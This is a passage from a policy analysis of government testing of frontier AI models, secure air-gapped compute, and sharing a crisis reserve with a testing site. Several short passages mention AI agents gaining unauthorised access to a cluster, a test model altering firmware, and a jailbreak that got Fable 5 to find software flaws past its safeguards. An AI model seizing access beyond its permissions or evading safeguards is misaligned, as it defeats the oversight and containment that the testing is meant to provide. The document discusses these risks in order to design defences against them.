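Leaks are another worry, because if a law put every developer's weights in one government building, spies would know where to look. Even without weights, collecting sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could attract attackers, the Congressional Research Service warns. A law could limit copies to the few tests that need them, but the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would leave that choice to the department.

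### The case for compulsory testing

The main weakness of voluntary access is that developers can refuse it. They have the most reason to refuse when they expect a bad result or are racing a competitor. The Congressional Research Service sees possible gaps if major developers decline, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short.

Mandatory testing could make delay easier for companies to bear. A company that waits 30 days when its rival doesn't loses a month, but if both have to wait, neither gains on the other. The benefit is smaller against foreign rivals, but a government can require tests of any model sold in its market, as the EU does.

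Models with published weights are harder to test before release. A Chinese developer can publish its weights without the US government's permission, and CAISI can only download the model and test it afterwards, as it did with DeepSeek's models. A law would at least cover American developers who publish weights.

### Who controls the tester

The strongest objection to compulsory testing in the United States is political, and events at CAISI in 2026 support it. The center hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as its director in April and pushed him out after four days. According to Tom's Hardware, White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon. His successor resigned after a few months. The administration has since renamed the center the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and in November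 it still had no permanent head. The center also had no permanent basis in law when it signed the May agreements.

In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Some people think being closer to the president could bring the center more money and attention. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might change or mute the center's findings to please the industry.

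Officials could also hold up a company they dislike by calling its model dangerous. If the test is secret, the company can't show that a favored rival did worse. Under the June order, the NSA sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It also uses frontier models for its own intelligence work, so when a model is very good at hacking, the NSA should report the danger but may want to keep the tool to itself. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes giving the assessment to federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure buildings and cleared staff and don't depend on money from AI developers. But they depend on funding from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so this would help more with technical errors than with political pressure.

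A law could guarantee the government access to models for testing while limiting its power to delay their release. The few developers above a high threshold would have to provide access, but they could release the model after 30 days unless officials convinced a judge with security clearance that it could cause severe harm. Developers could then not refuse a test, and officials would find it harder to punish a company quietly. The law would still work badly if the White House could dismiss the testers whenever it disliked a result, so Congress would also have to give the center a director with a fixed term and a duty to publish at least a summary of each test.

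## Using one secure facility for both crises and testing

A government with a legal right to examine a model still needs a secure place to run it. Testing might occupy such a site for only part of the year, so the government might also want to use the machines as a crisis reserve. Guards, staff and agreements can serve both purposes fairly easily, but accelerators are harder to share, mainly because a machine that has run a dangerous model in isolation needs careful cleaning before anyone connects it to a network.

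### The CAISI+ proposal

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a larger testing body, "CAISI+", that would have a role in emergencies. CAISI+'s director would advise the president on AI threats and could call emergency meetings of the National Security Council's senior committees.

CAISI+ would do its most sensitive work in a small air-gapped core built to SL5 and run less sensitive tests on a second pool of machines at the Energy Department's laboratories. For surge capacity in an AI crisis, the Federation suggests only that CAISI+ "may also want to coordinate" with the NSCR's pilot office.

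The Federation estimates that CAISI+ would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. Accelerators would be a small part of the setup cost, since 512 of them at $40,000 each come to about $20 million. But the 3,900 accelerators needed for the mass search of code described earlier would cost $156 million, as much as the entire low estimate for setup. The budget could therefore pay for a testing site but not for a reserve, which would have to use someone else's machines.

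The timetable looks too optimistic. The Federation wanted CAISI+ to be fully operational by early 2027, about 18 months after the start. CAISI would spend the first six months getting temporary access to classified machines at the energy laboratories and starting to procure the core. Construction would begin between months 12 and 18, leaving little or no time to finish an SL5 building. The emergency advisers could plausibly have been ready by early 2027, but they would have had to keep borrowing machines.

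### Which parts exist

In late 2026 there was no public evidence of an SL5 core, and the NSCR was still a pilot office. The link to the energy laboratories partly existed through the TRAINS task force, which includes experts from the Energy Department and the NSA, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. CAISI therefore has colleagues at agencies with suitable machines, though not necessarily a right to use them.

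CAISI also has far too little money. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's funding for fiscal year 2026 at about $15 million, part of it a loan from another government fund. The administration requested $27 million for 2027. IFP estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to do everything the White House assigns it in its AI strategy. Only about $6 million of that would go to computing, enough to rent fewer than 80 B200s for a year at $8.50 an hour each, so even this larger budget wouldn't pay for the Federation's core.

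In June 2026 President Trump started a separate plan, giving his science adviser and budget director 90 days to write a roadmap for computing in the military and intelligence agencies. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the roadmap should include both high-security AI computing facilities and an "AI test range". The memorandum does not specify whether these would share a building, and both depend on money from Congress.

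The president's closest equivalent to a main adviser on AI emergencies is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, not CAISI's director. Clayton leads the Super Intelligence Force, which, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), is reviewing how the government responds to AI incidents under its existing powers.

### The case for sharing

Using a reserve to test models keeps it in working order. Staff who load a new model every few weeks will notice a broken cooling pump or an expired password long before an emergency. They will also know how to get good results from the newest models, which would help most in a crisis involving one of them.

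Testing would probably leave the machines free for much of the year. By the earlier estimates, 512 accelerators need about five days to test one model in four setups on ten-hour tasks. Two such tests a month, roughly CAISI's average, would take 120 days a year. But tests are getting longer, and if each task took 100 hours, two tests a month would need about three clusters of that size, leaving no spare capacity to share.

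A single site also requires fewer staff, since a second one would need about ten more employees with security clearances just to staff its secure area around the clock.

Secure sites are slow to build, and there are few existing buildings to convert. The American Security Project reports that only about 1% of data center capacity is available. A government that insists on separate sites for crises and testing may spend several years with only one or none.

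### The case against sharing

Unlike a hurricane, an AI emergency creates a need to test AI models. If testing takes up a third of the year and unrelated crises take up 5%, or about 18 days, testing and crises will overlap on about six days a year. If AI causes all the crises, they could overlap on all 18. Sharing a facility therefore works better when the reserve is meant mostly for storms and epidemics than when it is meant for AI emergencies.

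Cleaning the machines between uses is a bigger problem. A model that is good at hacking might alter a machine's firmware during a test, so engineers have to replace the drives, check the firmware and get security officials to approve the machine again before it joins a network. They have to repeat this before it returns to isolated testing, in case someone on the network planted software to steal the next model. If this takes two days each way, a three-day job occupies the machines for a week, and the people who need help get none for the first two days.

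A test that goes wrong could also disable the reserve. If agents at a shared site gained the kind of access that OpenAI's agents gained to the company's own cluster, they could lock out the crisis teams or delete their work. Even a false alarm would interrupt the crisis work, because staff would have to stop the machines until they knew what had happened.

Power is another shared weakness. A cyberattack on the grid might cut off the computers that defenders need to stop it. The American Security Project describes data centers disconnecting unexpectedly from the eastern and Texas grids, and protesters attacking generators with homemade explosives. A small testing site can protect itself fairly well because a large diesel generator can supply the power it needs, about 1.2 megawatts for 512 accelerators at the ratio of chips to power used earlier. At the same ratio, 10,000 accelerators need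 about 23 megawatts.

Putting testing and the reserve at separate sites would make losing at least one of them more likely, but losing both much less likely. Suppose each site has a 2% chance of being down on the day of a crisis. A single shared site would then carry a 2% chance of losing both testing and the reserve. With two independent sites, the chance of losing at least one is about 4%, but the chance of losing both is 0.04%. Two sites on the same power grid could fail together, so most of this benefit depends on putting them far apart.

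### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government had to decide quickly whether a newly released model was dangerous, although no large attack was under way. Anthropic gives its account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company released Claude Fable 5 and a less restricted version, Mythos 5, on 9 June. Amazon researchers then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. On 12 June the government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

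The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. without details of the security concern, according to Cyber Daily. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that the order frustrated companies that worked on cybersecurity. Some approved American organizations got Mythos 5 back on 26 June, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

Anthropic says that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but others can easily check it. Government testers with the older models already loaded could have made the comparison within a day, and might have shortened the 18-day suspension considerably.

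### A suspected model, hour by hour

Suppose a developer releases a model on a Monday. By 8:00 on Thursday, six hospitals and four power companies have reported break-ins through the same unknown flaw in their remote-access software. One hospital finds signs that the attackers used the new model. The software's code is private and commercial clouds are full, so the defenders need the reserve.

The government in this example has a testing core of 512 accelerators and an agreement with an energy laboratory that owns 10,000 more. The laboratory has promised up to 60% of them in an emergency.

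| Time | The model | The defense | The machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 8:00 | The developer starts searching its logs for the attackers | CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, warns hospitals and power companies | A duty official puts the reserve on alert |
| 9:00 | The developer releases the key to an encrypted copy at the testing site | Officials ask the software maker for its code | Testers stop the test already running in the core |
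| 11:00 | Testers start 500 runs each on the new model and two older ones | The software maker confirms the flaw and sends the code | The oversight body approves taking 3,900 of the laboratory's accelerators |
| 12:00 | The developer closes the attackers' accounts | AI agents start searching the code for related flaws | The laboratory evicts research jobs after a ten-minute warning |
| 21:00 | The runs finish, and testers read a sample | Engineers review the first repairs | The core is free for longer tests |
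| Friday 8:00 | CAISI reports, and officials decide whether to restrict the model | The software maker releases its first fix | The search continues |
| Sunday 12:00 | Testers continue with harder tasks | The search ends, but customers are still installing fixes | The laboratory's researchers get their machines back |

The 1,500 test runs take ten hours and fit on 480 accelerators, 160 for each model. The results show whether the new model makes this kind of attack easier. Only the developer's logs and evidence from the hospitals can show whether the attackers used the model.

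Officials should use the comparison with older models to decide whether to restrict the new one. If the new model succeeded in 60% of its runs and the older ones in 55%, withdrawing it would hardly slow the attackers. If the older models succeeded in only 5%, officials would have a strong reason to restrict the new one. The Commerce Department imposed the June restriction, according to Newsday (2026), so it would presumably impose this one too.

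Defensive work would fall to other agencies. The president's June order on hacking tests, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), told CISA to direct the defense of civilian federal computers and the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the Treasury hadn't specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse.

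In the example, the defenders search the code with an older model because nobody yet knows how the new one behaves on a networked machine. The new model might search faster, and officials could switch to it if it does well in the core.

The two uses would compete little for accelerators, even if they shared them. Suppose the government had a single cluster of 4,000 accelerators. If testers kept 480 of them throughout, the code search would take about 80 hours instead of 72. If the search went first and left the testers with 100, their ten-hour test would take 50 hours. So it's better to give the testers what they need first. This works only in a large cluster, since the search would take about 23 days even on all 512 accelerators in the core.

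### What they must agree beforehand

The schedule is fast because little has to be negotiated on Thursday morning. The developer has already agreed to leave an encrypted copy of the model at the testing site for, say, 60 days after release, while keeping the decryption key. Testers would normally destroy their copy after a test, and a courier might need most of a day to bring a new one. Leaving a copy at the site adds some risk of theft, but a thief would also need the key.

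Anthropic has already promised to assign technical staff to work with government testers, notify the government of serious ways around its safeguards, and provide "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. This allocation would help with routine tests, but it is less suitable when officials suspect Anthropic's own model, because the company would control both the evidence and the machines.

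Officials also need a standard for deciding when to restrict a model. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for "jailbreaks", techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards. It would score each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. The companies benefit from high thresholds, so CAISI should set its own.

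Any restriction should come with a list of approved defenders who keep their access, so that an order aimed at attackers doesn't also cut off hospitals. The list needs to include government defenders. According to IFP, CISA still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos weeks after the model's release in the spring of 2026.

The laboratory and its researchers need to know whose computing jobs will stop for the code search. In the core, testing of another developer's unreleased model has to wait. If that developer has given the government 30 days of access and the emergency takes ten of them, the testers lose a third of their time. The agreement should specify whether those ten days count toward the 30.

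Finally, the government needs people it can call in that morning. The White House's June memorandum told agencies to start setting up a reserve of outside AI experts, like the one the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposes. The institute warns that conflict-of-interest rules slow hiring. Those rules matter here because the people who know the suspected model best work for its developer. They could help run the model while CAISI's own staff judge the results.

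### Three possible layouts

| Layout | In an AI emergency | Main weakness | Works best when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully shared machines | Testing and crisis work divide one cluster | Slow cleaning, and one failure stops both | Both kinds of work stay behind the same air gap |
| Separate sites | Both start at once | Two buildings and two sets of guards | An attack on a site is likely, or testing fills the year |
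| Protected testing core with a shared outer pool | Testing continues in the core while the pool does crisis work | The pool can't replace the core for secret tests | Tests are small and emergencies need many networked machines |

Full sharing makes sense for an intelligence agency that uses a finished model to search secret code. Neither the search nor the tests need an outside connection, so the machines never have to move between networks. Staff would still need to clean them between jobs, but a mistake would be less dangerous. A small country that can afford only one secure building might also choose this layout and accept the risk of losing both crisis and testing capacity at once.

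Separate sites are the best choice in a war, when an enemy has good reason to attack the reserve. They also help keep the test results unbiased. An agency that relies on a model for crisis work has a reason to hope the model passes, so it's better if a different agency runs the tests.

The protected core with an outer pool is probably the best fit for the United States at present, because the testing site would be small and the energy laboratories already have large machines. The Federation proposed something similar, but planned the pool mainly for testing. *CSIS's A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* warns that even the laboratories' air-gapped weapons systems are vulnerable to cyberattacks, and that the unclassified networks around them are less well protected. The core should therefore have its own accounts, storage, power and cooling controls, even if it is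 next to the pool.

Accelerators could still move from the core to the pool, as long as they never move back. New chips would start in the core, where testers need them for the newest models. After two years, engineers would clean and inspect them and add them to the pool. They would have plenty of time to do this properly, because nobody would be waiting for those chips in an emergency.

The core would also need a backup. Another 64 accelerators at a classified site that already has guards would cost about $2.6 million. They could finish the 500 runs on the suspected model in about 30 hours, so officials would still get an answer on Friday if the core lost power on Thursday morning.
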